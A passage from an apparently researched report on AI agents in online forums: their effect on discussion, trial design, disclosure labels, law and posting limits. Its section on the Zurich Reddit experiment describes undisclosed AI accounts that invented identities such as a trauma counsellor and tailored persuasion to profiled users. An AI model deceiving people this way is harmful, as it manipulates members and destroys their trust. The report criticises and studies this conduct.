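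With persona agents, students sent each other 37 replies, so at least half the students got no reply from another student. The true share is probably higher, because some students received several replies. In the human-only threads, 35 replies reached 27 students. If replies were spread the same way in the other threads, about 73% of students with generic agents and 61% of students with persona agents got no reply from another student.

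The agents therefore answered many students who would otherwise have received no reply, but they did not clearly lead students to reply to each other more. There is also no strong evidence that generic agents reduced replies between students. The drop from 0.48 to 0.35 is about nine replies across three threads, and one talkative pair could account for much of it.

The share of students who posted a second time was almost the same with and without agents. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that quick replies kept people in the discussion. Students who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and nobody in the human-only threads got one that fast. But quick replies probably reached students who were still at their screens and would often have posted again anyway.

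Students in the threads with generic agents felt more heard, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the human-only threads. Persona agents made no difference to this rating. None of the agents were labeled. For a forum whose main purpose is support, the gain from generic agents could matter more than the number of replies, but only if it lasts once members learn which replies came from agents.

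All students knew from the consent form that agents might take part, so those in the human-only threads may have replied to each other less than people on an ordinary forum would. That would make the threads with agents look better by comparison.

The small number of threads is a more serious problem. Students in the same thread read and answered the same comments, so the fairest comparison is between threads, and each condition had only three. There are 20 ways to divide six threads into two groups of three. Even if every thread with generic agents scored higher than every human-only thread, chance alone would produce a division that extreme, in either direction, 2 times in 20, or 10% of the time. This comparison therefore couldn't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the six threads with agents would help, but three human-only threads would still be a very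 small control group.

### How similar agents could widen the range of human comments

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents running on GPT-5.2 wrote 15 comments on each of 120 Reddit posts. The average semantic similarity was 0.541 among generic agents' comments and 0.458 among persona agents' comments, about twice the human figure of 0.225 given earlier. This seems at first to contradict their experiment, in which students wrote a wider range of comments when agents were present.

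Both results can be true because the simulation measured what agents write, while the experiment measured what people write after reading agents' comments. An agent can ask everyone similar questions and get a different answer from each person.

One student wrote about the family dog eating the Thanksgiving meal. A generic agent asked whether there was enough left to save dinner, and the student came back and continued the story, which nobody else in the thread could have done. Students wrote more about games, films, other holidays and personal experiences when agents were present, and more about common themes such as football and Friendsgiving (a Thanksgiving meal with friends) in the human-only threads.

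The agents' questions may not fully explain the range of human comments. Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments and persona agents in 54%, but the range was about the same with both. Persona agents wrote in the first person 94% of the time and often shared personal experiences, which may have reminded students of their own. The agents invented these experiences, and many forums would not accept that even if it made the conversation more varied.

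Readers also see the agents' comments, which could make the thread more repetitive overall. Suppose a thread has ten human comments and five by generic agents, roughly the mix in the experiment. That gives 45 pairs of human comments, 10 pairs of agent comments and 50 mixed pairs. The human-only threads average 0.40. If human pairs in this thread average 0.30 and agent pairs 0.541, the whole thread is more repetitive than the human-only threads only if the mixed pairs average more than about 0.46. They could exceed that if agents closely echo the comments they answer. This calculation is only a rough guide because the agents' figure comes from the simulated Reddit threads.

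The experiment's similarity figures come from the first 15 human comments in each thread, or 45 per condition, so one thread that turned to films could noticeably change the average. A wider range of topics also isn't always an improvement. Moving on to films does no harm in a chat about holidays, but in a thread about a boiler it would make the answer hard to find.

### Why some results look better than others

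Much of the difference in results comes from which outcome is measured. In the student experiment, agents left fewer students without a reply but made almost no difference to how many posted again. On Weibo, the bot increased comments on the posts it answered but not its users' overall posting. Across these studies, the clearest gains are in activity around a post, while the losses are in exchanges between people and in how they rate each other's comments.

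The AI's role also seems to matter. People have a reason to write when an AI asks them a question, whereas a summary gives them a reason to stop reading. Møller and colleagues compared several roles in one experiment and found that AI conversation starters lowered the ratings of replies, while ready-made replies did not. This makes it unlikely that AI text harms a discussion just by being there.

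None of the five studies tested an agent that settles arguments, although people already use agents this way. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million tweets involving Grok, the AI assistant on X, and found that users often treat it as an authority that can settle disputes. Such an agent could end a pointless quarrel, but it could also stop people from working out an answer together.

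No study varied the agents' share of posts to find the point at which agents stop helping and start crowding people out. Agents wrote about a third of the comments in the student threads. On Social.AI, where dozens of agents answered each post, participants in the diary study complained of too many similar replies. That point may lie between these two cases, but it probably depends on the forum.

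The student experiment also had an unusually easy topic, because people can't be wrong about their own Thanksgiving and have little to argue about. When people in the study by Møller and colleagues used a ready-made reply, they chose the agreeing one 51% of the time when discussing basic income and 43% when discussing cats and dogs. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, AI tools may hide disagreement on the subjects where forum members most need to hear it.

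Most of the studies were also short. Møller and colleagues observed half an hour of discussion, and the student experiment lasted four days. The main Weibo data cover one month, although the bot's effect also appeared in data from February to mid-March. Over such periods, novelty could explain some gains, and harms such as members leaving would hardly have time to appear. The Reddit study is long enough to show slow changes, but it can't establish their cause.

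Because these factors all differ between studies, comparing the studies can't show which matters most. A site that wants to know how agents would affect its own discussions has to run a trial.

### Why randomising people within a thread fails

If agents answer a random half of the people in a thread, comparing the two halves can give a badly wrong result, because the people the agents don't answer are still in a thread with agents.

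In a hypothetical thread of 20 people, each person would write one reply to someone else if there were no agents, so people would receive an average of one human reply. The site has agents answer ten of the people, chosen at random.

Suppose the agents' comments draw attention to the posts they answer, as CommentRobot's appear to do. People have time for only one reply each, so the total stays at 20, but 14 of those replies go to the ten people whom the agents answer. Alternatively, suppose the agents discourage everyone equally from replying, and the total falls to 14, with seven replies to each half.

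| What the agents do | Human replies per person in the answered half | Human replies per person in the ignored half | Effect the trial reports | Actual change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw attention to the posts they answer | 1.4 | 0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Put everyone off equally | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

In the first case, agents appear to more than double human replies, although people write no more replies than before. In the second, agents appear to have no effect, although the thread has lost 30% of its human replies. Adding more people to the trial doesn't correct these errors, because they come from the comparison and not from chance.

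Comparing whole threads avoids both mistakes. In the first case, threads with agents would average 1.0 human replies per person, the same as threads without agents. In the second, they would average 0.7.

### A trial that a site could run

A suitable trial can use records that most forums already keep:

1. **Choose the main outcome in advance.** The best choice here is the number of replies each human participant receives from other people. The site should also record the share of people who get no human reply, and any measure that matters especially to it, such as accuracy.
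2. **Assign each new thread at random.** The software should do this just after someone submits the opening post, so that nobody can choose a topic or a thread because agents will be there.
3. **Keep agents out of the control threads.** The site should also keep some whole sections of the forum free of agents. Members who spend their time answering agents in one thread may write less in others, which would reduce replies in the control threads too and hide some of the harm.
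4. **Fix what the agents do.** The trial should set how soon they reply, how often and in what role, and use the same labels the site would use afterwards. Members should know that the trial is taking place.
5. **Analyse threads as assigned.** Each thread contributes one average. A thread assigned to have agents stays in that group even if no agent found anything to say, because leaving it out would make the two groups different.

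A larger site could add a third group of threads in which volunteers give the early replies. If those threads did as well as the ones with agents, the benefit would come from a quick reply and not from AI.

The number of threads matters more than the number of people. Suppose control threads average 0.5 human replies per person, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between threads. A fall of 0.1 is then 0.4 standard deviations, so by the 16/d² rule given earlier, the site needs about 100 threads in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With three threads in each group, as in the student experiment, the smallest detectable change by the same rule is about 0.58 replies per person. A fall that large is impossible because the average starts at only 0.5.

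With 100 threads in each group, the difference between their averages would have a margin of error of about 0.07. If the threads with agents averaged 0.42 human replies per person, the estimated reduction would be 0.08 replies per person, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.15. The site could be fairly confident that agents reduced human replies, but not of the size of the reduction.

Testing whether agents drive people away takes longer. Most members will read both kinds of thread, so the site can't easily link their later behaviour to either one. People who start threads are easier to follow, because the site randomly decides whether agents will join a thread after it has been posted. The site can group these people by the first thread they started in the trial, then check how many in each group have posted again three and six months later.

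This follow-up needs many more threads. If 30% of people who start a thread normally return within three months, detecting a fall to 25% requires about 1,300 people in each group. A forum where 50 different people start their first trial thread each week would need a year to enrol enough people, so smaller forums would do better to run the same trial and pool their results.

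## Deciding what agents must disclose

A site that runs such a trial first has to decide how to word its labels, and so does any site that allows agents. The best-known case of AI accounts on a forum shows what can happen when nobody tells the members about them.

### An experiment that told nobody

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that convince them to reconsider. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count more than 1,500 comments from 34 accounts. None of the comments disclosed that a language model had written them.

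The team described its method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which it later withdrew:

1. A model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the reply.
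3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. Another model compared them in a knockout tournament.
4. One of the team's accounts posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

Because of that review, these accounts weren't quite AI agents in the sense used here. But software picked the threads and wrote the arguments, including the life stories in them, and readers could not tell that it had.

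Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from the specially trained model 9% and human comments 2.7%.

### How far to trust the persuasion rates

The AI replies measured three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but several features of the study make the true advantage uncertain.

The team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped the 583 that someone later deleted, which is more than half. People may delete a post because the argument went badly. If the three groups were equal in size, the remaining 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. If none of the deleted posts produced any, the overall rate would be 70/1,061, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, so deletions could account for much of the advantage but probably not all of it.

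The comparison also favours the software because each of its replies was the best of 16 attempts, while the human average includes hasty one-line objections. A fairer test in the draft compares the software with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Its personalised replies did better than about 99% of them, but these users write for fun and can't pick the best of 16 attempts.

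A delta is a rough measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that it is a yes-or-no signal from the original poster alone, so it misses smaller changes of mind. The paper also notes that the community attracts people who want a good-faith debate. Some posters may award a delta out of politeness. The team did not report asking posters weeks later whether they still held the new view.

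*We can't tell if we're being persuaded* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the study had no controls for bots or trolls, so its software may sometimes have been persuading bots rather than people. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that some of the supposedly human comments may also have been written with help from AI.

Laboratory studies have also found AI more persuasive than most people, so the general result is plausible. The evidence that personalisation helps is much weaker. The 95% intervals for the personalised and generic replies (13 to 25% and 12 to 23%) overlap almost completely, so the experiment did not show that personalisation, its most intrusive part, made replies more persuasive.

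According to the draft, no user ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments, but the accounts may still have been detectable. Alpert and Adams report that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts on its own, although they say the order of events is unclear.

### How members, Reddit and the university responded

The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators asked the team to apologise and not to publish the results, and they informed the community's members on 26 April. The community's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated content and bots, as Ho (2025) reported. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

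Members called the experiment "violating" and "infuriating". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. This harm doesn't depend on how persuasive the bots were, because members who had never changed their minds still learned that they might have been arguing with a program.

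Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had also refined its detection tools (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

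The university at first replied that the project had yielded important insights and posed minimal risks, though it formally warned the principal investigator. Within days it said the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised a stricter review process that would include consulting online communities before experiments.

The researchers apologised for breaking the community's rules but defended the study. They argued that the question was too important to leave untested, that they had reviewed each comment, and that "an unaware setting was necessary" because real manipulators don't announce themselves. The last argument has some force, since people may read a comment differently if they know it is part of a test.

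It justifies hiding which comments came from AI, but not hiding the whole study from the moderators. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. The team could have asked members to consent to a period in which some accounts might be automated, much as the Thanksgiving experiment did. OpenAI avoided the problem by testing its models on a downloaded copy of the community's threads, although old threads can't show how a live poster would have responded.

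Two further details weaken the defence. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The prompt for the profiling model also included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

### What the comments contained

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify 1,532 of them.

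| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93.3% |
| Refers to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or partly agrees | 72.6% |
| Appeals to first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Claims a personal or professional identity | 42.9% |
| Uses a vivid case as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |

The frequent disagreement is unsurprising because the community requires every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of comments targeted an identity, but their examples include passing references to "teenagers" and "American tourists". The figure therefore overstates how often the software used what it had inferred about a poster.

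Earlier research on the same community found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, so the AI comments seem to have relied on such claims unusually heavily. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human comments in the same threads, which would be a better test. The archive also doesn't show which condition each comment came from.

The appeals to first-hand experience matter most for disclosure. A language model has never worked in a hospital or raised a child, so if the classification is right, about 990 comments relied on experience that their writer didn't have. A reader can look up a law that a comment cites but can't check a stranger's life story. A reader who knew that the writer was a program would know that the story was invented.

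### What to disclose, where, and on whose word

A forum can require operators to disclose three things. The table shows what each would mean for an agent that recommends boilers on a home-repair forum.

| Disclosure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Automated account" | Who benefits from its advice |
| Operator | "Run by a boiler manufacturer" | Whether this agent gives support or sells |
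| Purpose | "Instructed to recommend our own boilers" | Nothing important, if it is true |

Naming the operator also exposes groups of accounts secretly run by the same operator. If five accounts recommend the same boiler, readers can tell from identity labels that programs wrote the posts, but they need the operator's name to see that all five accounts represent one company.

Where the label appears also matters. A label on an agent's profile is easy to maintain, but most readers of a thread never open the posters' profiles. A label on each post reaches those readers but adds some clutter. Readers can't see a machine-readable label, but software can use it to hide agents' posts from members who don't want to see them. None of these labels survives when someone copies the text and pastes it elsewhere.

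The simplest system relies on operators to declare their own agents, which works when they have nothing to hide. Readers are unlikely to spot the agents that go undeclared. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces with correct labels, false labels or none. The measured responses varied with the label but not with the actual origin of the face, so viewers had little basis for rejecting a wrong label. The study was small and concerned faces, but readers of a short, fluent comment have just as little evidence of whether a person or an agent wrote it.

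A platform can verify some labels itself. It knows which accounts post through its official interface for programs and can mark them automatically, although an agent that operates an ordinary web browser would not be marked. The platform can also check an operator's contact details. An agent's purpose is the hardest to verify because it depends on instructions that only the operator can see.

### Whether labels weaken persuasion

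*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, August 2026) tested the common expectation that an AI label makes readers resist what an agent argues. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. The researchers presented the chatbot as campaign outreach, and it behaved identically for everyone. One group saw no label. A second saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

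| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it afterwards. This is probably because participants didn't need the label to know that they had talked to an AI. In every group, including those without a label, 98 to 99% knew. Forum readers often can't tell whether a post comes from an AI, so this result doesn't show what a label would do there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the same reservation about content in social media feeds.

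In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read finished messages about policy, which is closer to what happens on a forum. The messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human policy expert, or not labeled. People seem to judge an argument mainly by its content, which is reasonable when they can assess the content themselves but less so when it relies on experience the writer invented.

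Disclosing an agent's purpose looks more promising, though the evidence is mixed. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A plain AI label had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but they remained just as convinced they were right and were no more willing to make up with the other person.

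The two experiments differ in what people could do with the information. Someone who knows that a campaign wants to change their view on a policy can look for flaws in its argument, and participants in the British experiment reported arguing back more. But someone who is told they are right has little reason to argue. This suggests that disclosing a purpose on a forum may help more against salesmen and campaigners than against agents that flatter.

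The British experiment also shows why operators might resist disclosure. People who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An operator who expects that reaction has a reason to describe the purpose vaguely or falsely, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### How labels affect trust in other posts

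People can trust a labelled text less and still find it persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative British sample, AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of an article but had limited other effects.

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts with images, half of them AI-generated, and asked whether each event had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label reading "AI-generated" lowered belief in an image by 0.091 (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations).

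The data don't establish the worrying possibility that people will believe unlabelled AI images because they assume someone would have labelled them. Belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs, which is an improvement, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which could be due to chance. Even if the full 0.019 increase applied to AI images, labels would lower average belief in them as long as they covered more than about 17% (0.019/0.110). This assumes that both effects stay the same at any level of coverage, which nobody has tested. Research described by CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, found that labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to trust false unlabelled content and to doubt true labelled content.

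Telling people that AI is present somewhere can spread suspicion. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. People distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Most forums with agents have both human and AI posts, so their members are likely to discount any post that looks automated.

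### False accusations against people

Members are bad at telling which posts to suspect. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected more than 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They trained a classifier to pick out accusations and found over nine million. Users mostly wrote "bot" as an insult, to deny that the person they were talking to was human. Assenmacher and colleagues therefore warn researchers not to treat such accusations as evidence that an account is automated.

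It is hard for people to disprove an accusation that they are bots, because a program could also have written anything they say. Labels identify the agents that carry them, but they help accused people only a little because an unlabeled account could still be an agent. A forum can reduce the harm by having members report suspected agents privately to moderators and by treating public accusations as personal attacks.

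### Aims a label can still serve

If the aim is to stop agents from winning arguments, an identity label will probably disappoint. It is better suited to other aims:

- **Choosing whom to talk to.** Someone in a bereavement group may want to hear only from people who have lost someone. They can act on a label even if it has no effect on how convincing they find a post.
- **Counting opinions.** In the earlier example of a planning proposal, labels on the five agents' comments would let readers see that most of the people commenting were against it.
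- **Exposing invented experience.** A reader who knows that an agent wrote "I had this boiler for ten years" can disregard the claim.
- **Holding someone responsible.** With an operator's name, moderators know whom to contact when an agent goes wrong.
- **Measuring the discussion.** Machine-readable marks let a forum separate human activity from agents' activity without a detector and its errors.

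None of the label experiments above measured these benefits. The first three benefits also depend on readers noticing and using the label. For counting opinions, labeling posts isn't enough, because a label on a post doesn't show which votes came from agents. A forum that lets agents vote would need to show their votes separately or leave them out of the score.

### What happens when only some agents comply

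All of these aims depend on how many agents carry a label. Suppose agents wrote 300 of a forum's 1,000 posts. If operators label 80% of the agents' posts, 760 posts have no label, and agents wrote 60 of them, or about 8%. If operators label only 20%, 940 posts have no label, and agents wrote 240 of them, or about 26%.

In general, if agents write a share a of all posts and operators label a share c of those, the share of unlabelled posts that come from agents is

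a(1 − c) / (1 − ac)

| Agents' posts with a label | Unlabelled posts that come from agents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

At 20% compliance, readers know little more about an unlabelled post than they would with no labels. If seeing some labels makes them more confident about the rest, they may be worse off. The table also shows that someone who picks an unlabelled post at random and calls its author a bot would be wrong 74% of the time at 20% compliance and 92% of the time at 80%.

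These averages don't show which operators comply. Suppose the 240 labelled posts come from helpful agents and the other 60 are disguised advertisements. Compliance is 80%, but none of the posts that readers most need a warning about has a label. Self-declaration rules tend to produce this pattern because operators with something to hide have the strongest reason to ignore them.

The forum can also label human posts as AI by mistake. If this happens to 2% of the 700 human posts, those 14 posts make up 5.5% of all labelled posts. Anyone whose post is mislabelled needs a quick way to have the label removed.

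A forum can estimate its compliance by checking a random sample of unlabelled posts by hand, with the cautions given earlier. If 16 out of 200 come from agents, that suggests about 61 agent posts among all 760 unlabelled ones. Adding the 240 labelled posts gives 301 agent posts, of which about 80% were labelled as required.

### What the law and platforms require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties bear on forums:

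- Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that answers a question in a thread seems to fall under this. The article doesn't prescribe a particular interface.
- Providers of systems that generate text must mark it in a machine-readable form. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market, so a provider should check which date applies.
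- Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Pawelczyk and colleagues note that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. The Act's duties on users of AI systems do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so a hobbyist whose agent chats about boilers has no such duty, although the company that provides the agent may have one.

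None of this requires an agent to reveal its purpose. The EU's rules on political advertising come closer by requiring advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that these rules don't govern chatbots, but they suggest using the rules as a model.

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly and conspicuously disclosing the bot. The law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, which excludes most independent forums, and it places no duty on the sites themselves. The Zurich accounts would probably have been legal under it even on a site as large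 as Reddit, because they weren't selling anything or trying to influence votes. The law may have been amended since it passed, so operators may want to check the current text.

China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. It also penalises people who remove these labels or who mark human work as AI-generated.

Reddit labels permitted automated accounts, under the policy described earlier, while Meta labels content. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with a more general "AI info" tag that links to details. Reddit's approach is better for a forum concerned about agents, because it labels participants rather than what they post.

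Neither Article 50 nor California's law requires forums to label agents that other people run, so most forums will need their own rule. A reasonable rule would require a visible, machine-readable label on every post by an agent and require the operator to give moderators a working contact. Operators who promote a product, a candidate or a cause would also have to state publicly who the agent works for and what they have told it to do.

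### Objections to mandatory disclosure

An account can carry an "automated" label without revealing anyone's name, which partly answers the objection that disclosure threatens anonymity. Pseudonyms let people ask about an illness or criticise an employer, and a rule that forces operators to identify themselves could expose them. A forum can keep operators' contact details private, but moderators can leak records or receive a court order to hand them over, so operators in repressive countries would still be at risk. A forum could accept an anonymous but working address from someone who runs a single agent and ask for a verified name only from those who run many or who advertise. Requiring every member to prove that they are human would be much more intrusive.

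Another objection concerns people who use AI to help them write, such as someone with dyslexia or a member who isn't fluent in the forum's language. Labeling their posts would treat them as machines, and the requirement would be nearly impossible to enforce. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 people tried to tell human posts from versions that AI had polished, and were right 49% of the time. They also rated the two kinds equally trustworthy. A rule about agents should therefore exempt human posts polished with AI.

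Forums would do better to base disclosure rules on whether people are speaking for themselves than on whether a person approved the post. The Zurich team approved every comment, so an exemption for approved posts would have covered its accounts. Someone who has AI tidy up a description of their own boiler is still reporting their own experience, while a researcher who approves a program's story about being a trauma counsellor is not. Even polishing can add things the person didn't say. In one prompt, Joos and colleagues told the AI to add a new idea, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy. People who use such tools should remain responsible for every claim in the post.

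The objection that disclosure carries a stigma has the most evidence. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. If a label makes readers dismiss a correct answer, the forum loses the benefit of that answer. The penalty also falls only on honest operators, which gives the others another reason not to disclose.

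Part of this loss of trust is justified, because readers should give less weight to an agent's claims of experience and to its apparent vote in a dispute. The rest depends partly on how the label is worded. "Automated account: answers questions from the manufacturer's manuals" is more useful for judging an answer than "AI-generated", because it includes the source. Forums can also avoid adding to the disadvantage by not automatically ranking labelled posts lower. If platforms apply labels themselves wherever they can, honest operators no longer have to put themselves at a disadvantage to competitors who don't disclose their agents.

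## Limiting how many agents join and how much they post

A forum can have too many agents even if it labels every one correctly, because labels don't reduce the number of posts that people have to read, moderate or scroll past.

### Why volume does harm when every post is acceptable

When a comment takes five minutes to write and 20 seconds to read, a person can't write much more than the other members can read. Agents remove this limit because each extra post takes the operator almost no time, while readers and moderators have no more time than before.

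Suppose people have written 20 comments in a thread, and readers look at about 20 before moving on. Agents then add 60 more, all polite and correct. If the order of the comments is unrelated to who wrote them, a reader now sees about five of the human ones. Sorting by votes helps, but someone has to read new comments before voting on them, and those early readers now have four times as many to read. This may not hurt a visitor who only wants to know the right boiler pressure, but it does hurt the people whose comments nobody reads, and they may stop writing.

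Moderators face the same problem as a queue. If they can review 500 items a day and 600 arrive, they fall behind by 100 a day:

backlog after t days = starting backlog + (arrivals per day − reviews per day) × t

After 30 days, 3,000 items are waiting, and a new item waits six days for review. If moderators check every agent post, two agents could cause nearly all of this backlog. At the default setting described earlier, they would add 96 items a day if they posted every time they woke.

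| Items arriving per day | Cut in arrivals | What happens to the 3,000 waiting items |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | none | The backlog grows by 100 a day |
| 500 | 17% | It stays at 3,000 |
| 480 | 20% | Moderators clear it in 150 days |
| 400 | 33% | Moderators clear it in 30 days |

A fairly small cut in arrivals is therefore enough to make a growing wait disappear. A limit a little under 500 is safer, because one set exactly at the moderators' capacity leaves them no spare time to clear the backlog after a bad day.

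Volunteers at arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, have this kind of queue. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that they led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submitted many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. He added that this could delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Most of these authors are presumably people using AI tools, not agents, but moderators have to screen every paper, whoever wrote it.

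### Kinds of limit and how to set them

A rate limit caps how many actions an account or operator may take in a given time. The simplest kind applies to each account. A forum can set it from its baseline records, for example at the number of daily posts that 99% of human members never exceed. The forum also needs an hourly limit, because an agent that uses its full daily allowance in one minute can take over a thread.

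A per-operator limit makes all of an operator's agents share one posting allowance, so someone with 50 agents can post no more than someone with one. The forum has to know who runs each agent, which is another reason to require a contact address.

Limits per thread stop agents from crowding a single conversation, which can happen even when the site's overall figures look fine. A forum could allow only one agent comment until two people have replied, or keep agents below a quarter of the comments. No study has established the right fraction, and a bereavement group could reasonably choose zero.

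A forum can also limit agents' share of all posts. If people write H posts a day and agents may write at most a share s of the total, the agents' allowance is

A = H × s / (1 − s)

With 900 human posts and a 10% share for agents, agents may write 100 posts. If human posting falls to 450, the allowance falls to 50. A fixed allowance of 100 would instead let agents' share rise to 18%. Using the previous week's average for H lets operators know the allowance in advance. The forum should divide the allowance among operators, because otherwise the first agents to post after midnight will use it up. An operator who passes off agents as people can still cheat, since those agents' posts count towards H and increase the allowance.

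An agent's posting allowance can also grow with its standing. A new agent might start with two posts a day and move up to five after 50 posts that moderators had no reason to remove, then drop back if it breaks a rule. Moderators' checks on a random sample of the agent's posts are a better basis for standing than votes, which operators can buy.

Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model to arXiv risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or an instruction the model left in the text. This requirement protects honest authors, but those who remove such evidence before submitting can avoid suspension.

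When moderators are overwhelmed, a site can temporarily stop accepting submissions on a whole subject. SocArXiv, a similar server for social science, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to ease pressure on moderators and give them time to draft a policy. Such a ban is easy to apply because moderators don't have to work out who or what wrote a paper. It also shuts out good work on the subject, although SocArXiv accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case.

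### When one operator has a thousand accounts

On a forum that limits each account to 10 posts a day, an operator with 1,000 accounts can make 10,000 posts a day. If the forum halves the limit, the operator can restore the total by opening another 1,000 accounts.

Reddit accounts are cheap to buy. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists advertised prices of 9.3 cents for a new account and 55.5 cents for one registered in 2022. At those prices, 1,000 new accounts would cost $93, and a rule requiring accounts to be a few years old would raise that to $555. Sellers may not deliver what they advertise, but a company promoting a product could afford even ten times these prices.

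Removing accounts quickly makes posting more expensive. A 9.3-cent account that survives for 30 days at 10 posts a day costs the operator about 0.03 cents per post. If moderators remove it after one day, the cost rises 30-fold, but only to 0.93 cents per post.

A forum therefore needs some way to connect accounts to the same operator, or to make each extra account costly.

| Requirement | What it adds | What it costs honest users |
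|---|---|---|
| Passkey or face scan on the user's own device | Someone was present at the check | Little privacy, but people need a suitable device |
| An ID that each person can get only once | One person can't verify many accounts | Usually a body scan, and trust in whoever runs the scheme |
| Government ID | A legal name that the site can hold responsible | Anonymity, and the risk that the records leak |
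| Deposit | Something to lose for each account | Money, and usually payment details |
| An established member who vouches for the account | A second person's judgment | Exclusion of newcomers who know nobody |
| Approval of each agent | Moderators know what it is meant to do | A delay, and some of the moderators' time |

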